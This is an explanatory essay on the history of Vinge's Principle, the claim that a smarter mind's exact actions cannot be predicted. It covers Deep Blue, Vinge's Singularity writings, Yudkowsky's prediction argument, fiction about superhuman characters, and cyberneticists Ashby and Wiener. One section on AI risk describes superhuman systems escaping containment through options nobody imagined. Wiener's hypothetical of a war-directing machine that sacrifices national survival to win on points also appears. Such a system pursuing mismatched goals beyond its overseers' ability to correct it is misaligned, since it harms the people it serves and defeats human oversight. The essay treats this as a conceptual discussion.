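# Vernor Vinge and the origins of the claim that smarter minds cannot be predicted

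## What the claim says and who made it

People cannot predict exactly what a mind smarter than their own will do. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, first ran into this problem when writing stories, and in 1983 he began to argue in print that it would one day apply to human history as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, later turned it into a rule about agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. The rule is now called Vinge's Principle, although the argument that usually accompanies it is Yudkowsky's.

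The standard example is a chess computer. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. It was the first computer to win such a match under tournament time controls, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project. Deep Blue's programmers expected it to play for a win, but they could not have predicted its next move.

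This may look odd, since they had written the program. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu explain how their machine chose a move. It worked through the possible moves from the current position, the replies to them, and the answers to those replies, and it scored the position at the end of each line. The score was a sum over about 8,000 features, such as the king's safety or a rook on an open file, and the team had chosen how much each should count. Deep Blue then played the move that led to the best score, assuming that the opponent also replied as well as possible. The rule is not mysterious, but applying it takes a great deal of calculation. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second, so a three-minute search covered more than 20 billion. A person checking one position a second, day and night, would need about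 700 years to choose one move.

Deep Blue's moves were hard to explain even after it had made them. *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* is a Scientific American interview from 1996, just after an earlier version of the machine had lost to Kasparov. In it, a publicity manager suggested that the team explain some of the machine's choices. Murray Campbell, the team's best chess player, answered that this was hard because the machine searched about 20 billion moves for each one it made. Feng-hsiung Hsu added that the team could see only one line of those moves.

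Campbell gave a fuller account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). While preparing for the matches, the team would see a move that looked wrong, assume a bug, investigate at length, and find that any other move would have lost or badly weakened the position. As the programs grew stronger, strange moves increasingly turned out to be good ones. These misjudgments by people who knew the program well are better evidence than the size of the search, because a huge calculation can still have an obvious answer.

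Deep Blue's programmers could rely on it to play towards a win. Campbell recalled finding horrendous errors in the code of chess programs that had still played sensible chess, because the search kept picking lines that came out well on the other factors. But playing to win did not guarantee a win. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell said that he had thought a drawn match the most probable result in 1997, and that he still expected a draw going into the last game. Kasparov was close to the machine in strength, but its programmers were much weaker. One of them, Joseph Hoane, remarked in 1996 that any cheap commercial program could thrash him.

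The claim concerns moves that an observer fails to predict because the player has seen further ahead. Some of Deep Blue's unpredictability had nothing to do with intelligence. Its hundreds of processors divided the work in an order that depended on small differences in timing, and Hsu told Scientific American that the same program, restarted in the same position, might behave differently.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, restricts the rule to exact moves in domains too complicated for perfect play. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives tic-tac-toe as the exception, because anyone who has learned the best move in every position can play as well as a superintelligent opponent and won't be surprised by its moves. Outcomes can still be predictable. Someone who comes to think more highly of a chess program grows less sure of its next move but more sure that it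 will win, which is known as Vingean uncertainty. The limit also depends on who is predicting. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that by 2005 newer computers could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had made, given enough time.

### Four versions of the claim

Writers on the subject use much the same words for four different things. Three of these are named after Vinge, which makes them easier to confuse.

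Vinge's Law is a rule about fiction. In Yudkowsky's wording, characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would need to be as smart as the character to know how it thinks. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* traces the rule to a note that Vinge published with his collected stories in 1987.

Another is a limit on forecasting history. Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, in a passage preserved in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass far beyond their understanding. He came to call this event the Singularity: the creation of superhuman intelligence, seen as the point past which human forecasts stop working. (Superhuman intelligence here means a mind that outperforms the best humans at thinking, whether it is a machine, a network or an enhanced person.)

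Vinge's Principle, by contrast, is a limit on predicting what a particular agent will do. It doesn't depend on a historical upheaval, and even a good chess program illustrates it.

The claim also raises a design problem, which Yudkowsky calls Vingean reflection. An agent that builds a smarter agent, or rewrites its own program, has to decide whether to approve this successor without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do.

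Evidence for one version of the claim is not automatically evidence for the others. Deep Blue baffled its programmers, which supports Vinge's Principle but is very weak evidence for the much larger thesis that forecasts of human affairs will fail. A novelist's difficulty in writing a genius is even weaker evidence for that thesis.

### Vinge, Yudkowsky and MIRI

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University who gave up teaching in 2000 to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. His first story appeared in 1965, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) shared the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction. The obituary in the science fiction magazine Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), describes him as known for the idea of the Singularity and for "gripping hard science fiction".

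Hard science fiction, in a definition by the writer Allen Steele that appears in SF Encyclopedia's *Hard SF*, has "either established or carefully extrapolated science as its backbone". Its writers ask what life would be like if that science were true, and they almost always assume that the problems in their stories have solutions. A fantasy writer can include a god without explaining its reasoning, but a writer who extrapolates the progress of computers eventually reaches a machine smarter than the writer, and still has to decide what it does. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vinge (1993) suggested that hard science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel this difficulty, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do.

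Yudkowsky came to the subject through artificial intelligence and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview by a journalist who finds his views preposterous, introduces him as an artificial-intelligence theorist and, in quotation marks, a "decision theorist". He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which listed him as a research fellow when it published Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. While Vinge was interested in what people could say about the future, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI wanted to know how an agent could reason soundly about a smarter one. In 2013 they set out a version of that problem in mathematical logic, where Löb's theorem, a result about what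 a formal system can prove about its own proofs, was an obstacle.

### Why the claim matters to AI risk

Vinge's Principle matters to people who study AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems will do serious harm, because it would limit how engineers can show that a system is safe. For a simple machine, they can go through what it will do in each situation and check that none of it is harmful. If Vinge's Principle is right, nobody can do this for a system smarter than its makers, so their assurance has to come from knowing what the system is trying to do.

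Deep Blue's programmers were in this position on a small scale. Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that they decided to run the program without knowing its moves, Kasparov's replies or how the game would end. They had studied how it searched, and they had good grounds for an abstract belief that it was trying to win by effective means. "Trying" here means that the program ranked outcomes and picked the moves that led towards the high-ranking ones, which need not imply any inner life.

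A list of forbidden actions does not solve this problem, because it cannot name an action that nobody has thought of. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people cannot effectively imagine or search through a system's options, so the system can do things they never thought of. In the strong form, people might not recognise the system's solution even if someone described it to them beforehand, like a person from the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner.

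Expert review helps, up to a point. Before the 1997 match, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against Deep Blue day after day and sent the team notes on moves that looked suspicious, including moves the machine had only considered. Sometimes the search or the scoring was at fault, but Campbell told the Computer History Museum that at other times the move was sound and the grandmaster was wrong. Telling these cases apart was slow and painful, and took up most of Campbell's time. The team could study a bad move for as long as they liked because it did no harm in a practice game.

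Chess is also a favorable example because the team knew what Deep Blue was aiming at. They had built the scoring themselves, and no one disputes what counts as checkmate. Looking back twenty years later in Scientific American, Campbell described more recent systems based on neural networks as tending to be black boxes, with millions of parameters and little ability to explain what they recommend. When engineers train a system like that, they also have to find out what its aim is, and the case for relying on aims instead of actions is only as good as their means of finding out.

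### Three arguments to keep apart

Three arguments for the claim recur in the literature, often without a label. Two are Vinge's and one is Yudkowsky's.

1. Change would no longer come from us, so what follows would be in some sense unknowable (Vinge).
2. Our models would stop working once something smarter than human beings existed (Vinge).
3. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all (Yudkowsky).

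Vinge put the point about the source of change most plainly in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction: "the creative impetus would not be from us". This alone does not show that the result would be "unknowable", since people do not cause the tides but can predict them years ahead. The argument also requires that we be unable to understand how the new source of change works.

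The point about models comes from the 1993 essay, where Vinge describes the Singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded". Every model of human affairs is based on a record in which humans were the most intelligent actors, so it has no data on what happens once they no longer are. This counts against existing models, but people might still be able to build better ones, and in his 1987 note Vinge wrote of new models taking over where extrapolation breaks down.

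Yudkowsky's reasoning, the prediction argument, does not rely on history. If a weak player could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, that player could make the predicted moves and play as well as Deep Blue. But the player is by assumption weaker, so the player cannot predict Deep Blue's move in every position. Vinge's 1993 essay does not contain this argument. It mentions chess programs only in a proposal to admit teams of humans and computers to tournaments.

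This argument is the most rigorous of the three, but it also claims the least, as Yudkowsky's later work on predicting outcomes made clear. It shows that the weaker player must fail to predict some of the stronger player's moves, but not how many or which. Many of Deep Blue's moves surprised nobody. For the opening of each game, it had a library of standard moves that grandmasters had helped the team choose.

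## Before 1983: writing characters smarter than their author

Vinge ran into the problem as a teenager. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he set out to write about the first man to have a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that the technology seemed within reach. He thought memory was only the retrieval of information, so hardware should be able to improve human reason as well. His plot included experiments on chimpanzees, since scientists would try the device on animals first. When he told his younger sister the plot, she said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first. It had an obvious ending, and he expected that once it had made him famous he could write "the important story, the one with a human hero".

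John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" and published it in March 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose brain works together with a powerful computer at a secret underground base in Michigan. Through an oversight, the computer is still connected to the government's central files, so Norman can recall anything the United States has on record.

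Norman has a great deal of knowledge but not much sense. One of the scientists in charge of him says he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. When he steals a light aircraft, he instantly knows its runway length and stalling speed, but he pulls the nose up too steeply and the plane drops. When he needs a pass code in a hurry, a mathematical report on pass codes floods his mind and he screams. Vinge could write Norman by looking facts up in a reference book. To write a grown man with the same link, Vinge would also have had to know what such a man would do with all that information.

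Vinge never wrote that story. He once tried something similar, and Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The quotation comes from Vinge himself, who printed it roughly twenty years later, in 1987, in the note that eventually gave Vinge's Law its name. He quoted only the opening, so we don't know how Campbell argued the point or whether he also thought the story was bad.

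Vinge concluded from the letter that writers should avoid showing a superhuman mind at full strength. They can keep the character offstage, or show the character in childhood, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in his story "The Idealists". Vinge added an option Campbell had never mentioned to him, which is to show the superman once he is senile. An episode of the television comedy *Quark* had tried this, and Vinge found it very funny.

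### Superhumans in earlier fiction

Other writers had been working around the same difficulty for half a century. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang surveys their methods in an essay on J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, a 1911 novel that critics generally consider the first about superhuman intelligence. MIT Press reissued the novel with an introduction by Chiang in March 2025, according to HILOBROW's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (2025). The website Literary Hub carries the essay as *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*.

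Beresford's prodigy, the boy Victor Stott, dies before he can do much, so Beresford does not have to imagine what Victor would have done. Chiang identifies the same device in later stories. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and John Taine's *Seeds of Life*, a superhuman character plans to conquer humankind, then dies or regresses before he can act.

The hero of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) lives longer than Victor and is more practical. He learns to fight after meeting a bully, and after interviewing an industrialist he decides that money is the best route to independence. An ordinary clever boy could have thought of these sensible steps, which is presumably why Stapledon could invent them. John also finds that other superhumans came before him. They have had little effect on the world because they prefer to hide, so Stapledon does not have to invent any effects. John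 and his companions eventually set up a colony, the nations of the world come to see it as a threat, and the colonists choose to die rather than fight the whole planet.

An unnamed journalist narrates *Odd John*, and another narrates *The Hampdenshire Wonder*. The critic Alexei Panshin compares this sort of narrator to an adoring cocker spaniel gazing at its master. Panshin argues in *Man Beyond Man* that science fiction writers before 1940 assumed ordinary people could not understand a superman's thoughts and motives, and treated this as a central proof that he was superior. A baffled narrator is also very convenient, because he reports what he sees and the author need not understand the superman any better than he does.

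Campbell had given much the same rule to another writer more than twenty years before he gave it to Vinge. Around the end of 1939, the Canadian writer A. E. van Vogt proposed *Slan*, a novel about a new and higher kind of human being, told from that being's point of view. Campbell said it was impossible. The evidence is a letter, quoted by Panshin, that Campbell wrote to the writer E. E. Smith some twenty-five years later. In it he recalled saying that "you can't tell a superman story from the superman's viewpoint" unless you are a superman, and added that van Vogt "proved me 100% wrong". This episode, like Vinge's, rests on memory, but here the memory is Campbell's own.

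In *Slan*, van Vogt wrote a character smarter than himself by making his superman a child. Jommy Cross is a nine-year-old telepath who knows very little about his own kind and is on the run from people who want to exterminate them. *Astounding* (now *Analog*) published the story in 1940, and it was easily the magazine's best-liked story that year.

Campbell could admit this and still tell Vinge that nobody could write such a story if he thought that the rule held and van Vogt had found a way around it. He explained the novel that way to Clifford Simak, another of his writers. A superman can't be fully portrayed, he wrote, but he has to grow up, and on the way he passes through stages at which he is only the equal of an adult human. The writer shows him at those stages, and the reader's trust carries over to the final stage, when he has "passed beyond our comprehension". Vinge likewise advised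 showing superhumans as children, and he probably got the idea from Campbell.

Panshin thinks that Campbell misunderstood the book. Jommy is simply more able than the people around him, and his abilities grow and might keep growing, but for van Vogt there was no final stage at which the superman passes beyond human understanding. If superiority is a matter of degree, a writer may well manage a character somewhat cleverer than the writer, and the rule begins to apply only as the gap widens. Yudkowsky's wording of Vinge's Law allows for this, since it excludes only characters *significantly* smarter than their authors.

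Campbell's condition, "unless you're a superman", also contains an early form of Yudkowsky's reason for the law. To write a superior mind's thoughts from the inside, an author must be able to think them. This is close to the prediction argument, but Campbell was talking here about a character's point of view and did not mention predicting anyone's moves.

Daniel Keyes used the forbidden point of view in "Flowers for Algernon" (1959). Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, tells the story in progress reports written before and after an operation that temporarily makes him a genius. His early reports are full of misspellings, the later ones are fluent and learned, and then the mistakes come back. Readers judge his intelligence by comparing him with his earlier self, so Keyes doesn't need to produce a thought that no human being has had. Charlie does find the flaw in the theory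 behind his operation, but Keyes gives the reader the finding and leaves out most of the research. Even at his best, Charlie is a brilliant human scholar, and Keyes had real ones to imitate.

### How far an author can cheat

An author has much more time to think than a character does. In *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, a 2018 episode of the podcast Writing Excuses, the novelist Dan Wells describes a scene in his novel *Bluescreen* in which the heroine, a hacker, has to stop a shootout between two gangs without a gun. Wells was stuck for a few days before he remembered that he had already given everyone in the book a computer in the head, with advertisements that pop up in front of their eyes. The heroine floods the gangs with advertisements until they can't see to shoot. She thinks of this in seconds, so she appears to think tens of thousands of times faster than Wells did.

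Wells used something he had already written. An author can also go back and plant the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters, while the character has to solve it with whatever happens to be there. This is one of three devices in Yudkowsky's *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, a series of posts that he had just finished when katydee (2014) recommended it on the web forum LessWrong.

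Another device is to choose only problems that the character can solve. Wells gives the example of Sherlock Holmes, who sees the dirty knees of a man's trousers and realizes the man has been digging a tunnel into the building next door. Conan Doyle could decide on the tunnel first and then add the dirty trousers as a clue. Holmes has to infer the tunnel from the trousers, which is much harder because trousers get dirty in many ways.

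The last of the three devices helps the author most, because the author can declare that a clever plan works. A novelist can write that the gangs stopped shooting without finding out whether they would have. Real plans often seem excellent and then fail for reasons that nobody foresaw.

Authors can borrow other people's thinking too. Mary Robinette Kowal told Writing Excuses that she has dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, and can't do arithmetic, yet the heroine of her novel *The Calculating Stars* is a brilliant mathematician. Kowal leaves blanks in her manuscripts for experts to fill in. For the one scene in which the heroine explains a formula at length, Kowal used about a sixteenth of a formula from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. A character can therefore know far more than the author, but no more than the author and the author's sources combined.

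Some of the podcast's other suggestions add no thinking. The people around a character can treat her as brilliant, and she can act with great confidence. Kowal writes out a character's reasoning in full early in a book and later gives only the conclusions, because by then readers will assume the reasoning is there. These methods influence the reader's opinion of the character, but they fail when she has to do something clever where readers can see it. Wells compares this to a horror film finally showing its monster, which should have stayed hidden if it falls short of what the audience expected.

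Yudkowsky's guide grants that authors can get out more intelligence than they put in as labor, but adds that "you cannot get something for nothing". It criticizes Hollywood writers for trying to portray genius without doing any mental work. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that Hollywood's idea of an intelligent character is someone who has memorized a lot of scientific facts. The page also says that an intelligent villain should at least notice any flaw in a plan that everyone in the audience can see. An author can meet that standard by showing drafts to enough people, which removes stupid mistakes but doesn't supply a plan that none of those people could have thought of.

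These devices convey speed much better than quality of thought. The science fiction writer Larry Niven has observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write. This is because the author compresses only the time. If Niven spends three months on a puzzle and his character spends three seconds, the character looks far faster, but Niven was able to work out every step himself. He cannot use this method to give the character a solution that he could never have found or would not have recognized.

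On the blog Classics of Science Fiction in March 2025, James Wallace Harris answered Chiang's essay and called Campbell's rule silly. Campbell's magazine had described space travel long before NASA existed, and atomic bombs before 1945, so writers can describe what nobody has experienced. People can't know what it is like to be a dog, but they can study a dog's senses and work out a good deal about what it perceives. Harris suggests treating superhumans the same way, starting from abilities that some people already have, such as exceptional memory, and asking what slightly better versions would allow. In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, for example, genetically engineered people need less sleep, so they have more time to learn and work.

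Harris is right about the letter as Vinge quotes it. Plenty of people have written stories about superhuman intelligence, and Campbell himself had published some of them. But the comparison with space travel and atomic bombs leaves out the main difficulty. A writer in 1940 could describe a city after an atomic explosion without knowing how to build the bomb. A writer whose character outwits everyone on Earth has to explain how, or else leave that part out, which is one of Vinge's evasions. Harris's examples also stay close to the human range. Kress's sleepless people have extra hours, the advantage that authors find easiest to write, and Charlie Gordon reaches only the top of the human scale.

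### Machines that beat their designers

Novelists were asking whether an author could create a mind better than the author's own. Engineers designing the first game-playing programs separately came to a similar question, whether a machine could play better than its designer. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) conceded that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer" under some circumstances. The article did not treat this as alarming, since a designer tired of losing could easily alter the machine to play worse.

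W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", he argued that it can, and Ashby (1956) developed the reasoning in an article on amplifying intelligence. Listing possible moves takes little intelligence, he argued, but selecting the right one is hard. A designer can build a machine to do the selecting, and the machine may select better than the designer does. To the extent that intelligence consists of good selection, such a machine is more intelligent than its designer.

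This works because the designer only has to supply a test of success, such as winning the game, and the machine can find moves that pass it. Novelists have no such machine, and their only test of whether a character's plan would succeed is their own opinion. Ashby's argument therefore does not weaken Vinge's Law, though it removes one reason for doubting that real machines could surpass their makers.

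Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, thought this possibility was dangerous. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program for playing checkers. Like Deep Blue much later, it scored moves on a list of factors, but it also adjusted the weight of each factor itself. From time to time it stopped to analyze past games and calculate which weights best fitted the won games. After ten to twenty hours of this, it was clearly better than its programmer, and people who had played against it said its tactics could be quite unexpected.

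Wiener set aside games like tic-tac-toe, as later statements of Vinge's Principle do, but he worried mostly about time. He conceded that people may be unable to build a machine whose behavior they could never understand. Understanding it may still take them longer than the machine takes to act, perhaps by years or generations, and criticism that arrives after the damage is of little use. He compared the operator to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. The boy might have drowned if someone had needed to search the master's library for the spell to stop the broom.

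He also worried about the goal such a machine would pursue. If the military trained a learning machine to direct a nuclear war, the machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, knowing that the machine was trying to win would not be reassuring, because it might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

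Wiener wrote that machines could outrun human understanding simply because they work faster, even if they did not surpass human intelligence in any way. A novelist can spend months working out what a quick mind does in seconds, whereas Wiener's operator has only seconds to work out something that might take months.

According to Citizendium's *John W. Campbell*, Campbell and Wiener became friends when Campbell was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, around 1930. That was long before either man made the remarks discussed here, and their friendship is no evidence that one took the idea from the other. Later writers linked the two men's ideas. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy opens *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) with three quotations: a line about machines whose "unforeseen strategies" baffle their programmers, taken from the summary printed under the title of Wiener's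 article; Vinge's remark that writers face a problem whenever they consider intelligences greater than their own; and a sentence of Yudkowsky's on the creative unpredictability of intelligence. Wiener thought that programmers might understand their machine if they had long enough, while Campbell, in his letter to Vinge, offered writers no such hope. This difference is easy to miss when the quotations appear together, because they look like three statements of one idea.

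## 1982 to 1992: the Omni column, the 1987 story note and the novels

Campbell's letter was about one story. By 1982 Vinge was making a similar claim about human history, and that year he made it on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge* (2003), an interview for the magazine Strange Horizons, that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense there.

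Vinge explained his reasoning to Locus in January 2001, in remarks that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes. He said it had occurred to him on the panel that if people ever got a "human-equivalent intelligence", things would very soon be very different. The creative impetus would no longer come from humans, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". He was speaking almost nineteen years after the panel and may have put the idea more neatly than he did at the time.

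The remark leaves out a step. A machine only as intelligent as a person doesn't take the creative impetus away from human beings, any more than a newly hired engineer does, so Vinge's conclusion holds only if much better machines quickly follow. Salon's 1999 profile *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* describes the missing step, in which computers that can upgrade themselves improve very fast, become far more intelligent than people and remodel civilization as they please. The statistician I. J. Good had published much the same idea in 1965, though Vinge did not find the paper until much later.

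"Singularity" is a mathematical term for a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x shrinks towards it. Vinge was using the word as a comparison, since he had no equation for human history with such a point in it. When he put the idea into print, he took the comparison from physics. He told Blaschke that his mathematical background did not specially qualify him to reach conclusions like this one.

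### The *Omni* column

The column ran on page 10 of *Omni* in January 1983, under the heading "First Word". Vinge remembered it as about 900 words long. On his web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists it as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary records no earlier use of "singularity" in this sense. A blogger who writes as Socrates posted Josh Calder's scan of the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (2012).

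Vinge introduces the word in a five-sentence passage that begins with a forecast: "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." He gives no date, but he evidently expected the change within a hundred years, because he goes on to say that any story set more than a century ahead needs special arrangements.

As a result, Vinge writes, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity", which he compares to the tangled space-time in the middle of a black hole. He calls the transition "impenetrable" and expects people to be quite unable to understand the world that follows.

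The comparison combines two different problems. At the center of a black hole, the equations of general relativity, the standard theory of gravity, give infinite values and so cannot describe what happens. Physicists generally hope to fix this with a better theory. The center is also hidden, because no light escapes from within a certain distance of it, and a better theory would not supply the missing information. "Impenetrable" suggests this second problem, although the word "singularity" refers to the first. Astronomers can still say a good deal about a black hole from outside. If they know its mass, they can work out how nearby stars will move around it.

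Vinge believes that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He does not explain why, but the reason seems to be that travel between the stars is much harder than building a better computer, so a civilization that can travel between the stars has probably already built one. Twenty years later he told Blaschke that he liked to write about interstellar empires, but that they now looked like events of a post-human era. He found this sad, since "the present-day audience and I are not post-human".

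Vinge ends the passage by saying that a writer who wants a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between. The war sets technology back, so the people in the story have only recovered to a level that readers can follow. He gave Blaschke a more general version, in which an enormous disaster leaves a mixture of technologies that a writer can still describe.

Vinge argues for the two claims about fiction, at least in outline. If superhuman minds arrive within a century and the world then becomes unintelligible, realistic stories about later centuries do need something to hold those minds back. But he gives no support for the forecast in this passage, and his only support for the loss of understanding is the comparison to a black hole, which illustrates the claim without giving a reason to believe it. The argument about the creative impetus would give a reason, but it comes from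 his recollection in 2001.

He later became more cautious about the forecast. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented the Singularity as one scenario among several, admitted that it was "a little extreme", and called it the most likely of those that were not disasters. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason, he said that it might not happen at all. He put nuclear war first among the things that could prevent it. He also thought that people might never work out how to connect the parts of an intelligent machine, however powerful the hardware, or that they might have badly underestimated how much computing a brain does. Any of these would keep the future intelligible, so a writer in 1983 could have supposed that machines never became intelligent instead of imagining a war.

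Readers could easily take the idea to be about speed. In a story by Marc Stiegler that *Analog* published in April 1989, a character credits Vinge with envisioning Singularity and says it will come when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. Vinge did worry about speed, and told Salon that in the early 1960s a writer could easily have ideas that would not come true for twenty or thirty years, but that writers could now barely keep up. A friend who read his novella "True Names" when it came out in 1981 found it "too far out", and four years later she found it "really too conventional".

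But a story that goes out of date is a different problem from a story that nobody can write. If engineers get ahead of a novelist, the novelist can read about their work and use it in the next book. If change were only rapid, people would still run the world, and they could in principle understand it if they had the time. But Vinge told Locus that the fundamental reason for the Singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human beings.

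### The 1987 note

In 1987 Vinge published a collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*, that included "Bookworm, Run!". In his note to that story, he quoted Campbell's letter and advised writers to keep their supermen offstage. He then explained that he had discovered a problem while writing about the chimpanzee, when he tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Writers face this problem, he continued, "every time we consider the creation of intelligences greater than our own".

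Vinge then reused a sentence from the column almost word for word, writing that when this happens, human history will have reached a kind of singularity and the world will pass beyond our understanding. The differences are small, but nearly all of them weaken the claim. He dropped "We will soon create", so the note makes no forecast about dates, and he changed the 1983 phrase "far beyond" to "beyond". He also replaced the black hole with a description of the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

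This description is more precise and more hopeful than the black hole comparison. It refers to a failure of theory, without suggesting that something blocks our view. If extrapolation breaks down because the old trends no longer hold, people may still be able to find a model that works after the change. But Vinge doesn't say who would apply the new models, and they wouldn't help us if only a superhuman mind could construct them.

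In the 1987 note, Vinge also presents his failure to write a superhuman character as a case of the difficulty he raised in the 1983 column, that a writer could not describe the world of 2200. The column's passage on writers discussed only dates and settings and did not make this connection. Arbital dates Vinge's Law to the 1987 note, which is consistent with this.

A writer can face either of the two problems without the other. Stapledon could describe the England of *Odd John* because he lived in it, and had trouble only with John. A writer who sets a story in 2200 has to decide what the streets look like and who governs, even if the story has no superhuman characters.

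Ramshackle Vampire's blog post *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) argues that if human beings can't understand a person of superhuman intelligence, they can't understand a society built by such people either. It interprets the 1983 column as Vinge building on that implication of Campbell's letter. Vinge did connect the letter with the Singularity, but he did so in the 1987 note. His remarks in the column about what haunts writers do not mention Campbell.

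The reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, because a society is sometimes easier to predict than any of its members. An economist who has no idea why a particular man buys coffee can still predict that people will buy less of it when the price doubles. The impossibility of writing a superhuman mind from the inside doesn't settle whether a society of such minds would be predictable in a similar way.

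"A bright fellow like Mark Twain could predict television", Vinge writes in the note, but such extrapolation is forever beyond a dog. Twain, who died in 1910, lacked only information, and someone from the 1980s could have explained television to him in an afternoon. Nobody will ever be able to explain it to a dog, even one that has lived in the same room as a television for ten years with all the evidence in front of it.

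The comparison with the dog separates not knowing something yet from being unable to know it, which the column had not done clearly. It doesn't show which would apply to people facing a superhuman mind, though Vinge assumes we would be in the dog's position. People differ from dogs in ways that may matter here, because they can follow explanations in words, keep records over centuries and use machines for calculations no one could do unaided. But we might be as unaware as a dog is of what we can't understand.

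A dog can predict a lot of what its owner does. It knows that when its owner picks up the lead, they are going for a walk. It is right nearly every time, without understanding what a lead costs, why there is a law about leads or what its owner is thinking. So being unable to share a smarter mind's thoughts does not make that mind's behavior completely unpredictable. Vinge chose the example of forecasting an invention, which a dog has no chance of doing.

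In 2007 he told Reason that events beyond the Singularity were as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. He gave no further argument for this claim, which is much stronger than his earlier one about the dog because a flatworm doesn't even know that there is an audience.

Neither Vinge's remarks on writers in the Omni column nor the 1987 story note contains the prediction argument. Yudkowsky added that kind of reason later, when he reworded Vinge's advice as a law.

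Vinge ends the note by saying that writers can still "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge". To hang ten is to ride a surfboard with all ten toes over the front, as far forward as a surfer can stand.

### *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge had been doing this for some years. *The Peace War* began as a serial in *Analog* in May 1984, sixteen months after the column, and its sequel *Marooned in Realtime* ran in the same magazine from May to August 1986, according to SF Encyclopedia. Ramshackle Vampire describes *The Peace War* as a post-holocaust adventure, which is close to the method the column described, in which a catastrophe comes between the reader's time and the story's. Vinge told Reason that he thought the Singularity was present in the book, "but far offstage".

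Both novels depend on an invention called the bobble, a spherical field inside which time stops. Someone who enters a bobble set for a thousand years feels nothing and steps out a thousand years later. Nothing outside can reach them in the meantime. By the second novel, people have been using bobbles for many purposes, including one-way travel into the future.

Then, in the 23rd century, everybody disappears except the people inside bobbles. As their bobbles burst, the survivors come out to empty, ruined cities. Two of them, Yelén and Marta Korolev, skip forward in their own bobbles over fifty million years, collecting the rest until there may be enough people to start the human race again.

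The characters in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* are not certain why everyone disappeared. Two of the space travelers among them, Della Lu and Tunc Blumenthal, suggest that human beings became so intelligent that they left for some other kind of existence. Others think aliens attacked. Ramshackle Vampire believes Vinge prefers the first explanation, but points out that he never says so outright. The novelist Jo Walton states as fact in *Vernor Vinge's Marooned in Realtime* (2009) that everyone disappeared in a Singularity.

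Lu has looked for evidence over a life of about 9,000 years, most of them spent alone exploring the galaxy. She has found that intelligent life is extremely rare, and the two other civilizations she came across had both vanished in much the same way. This doesn't settle the question, because either an invasion or a departure would leave an empty planet.

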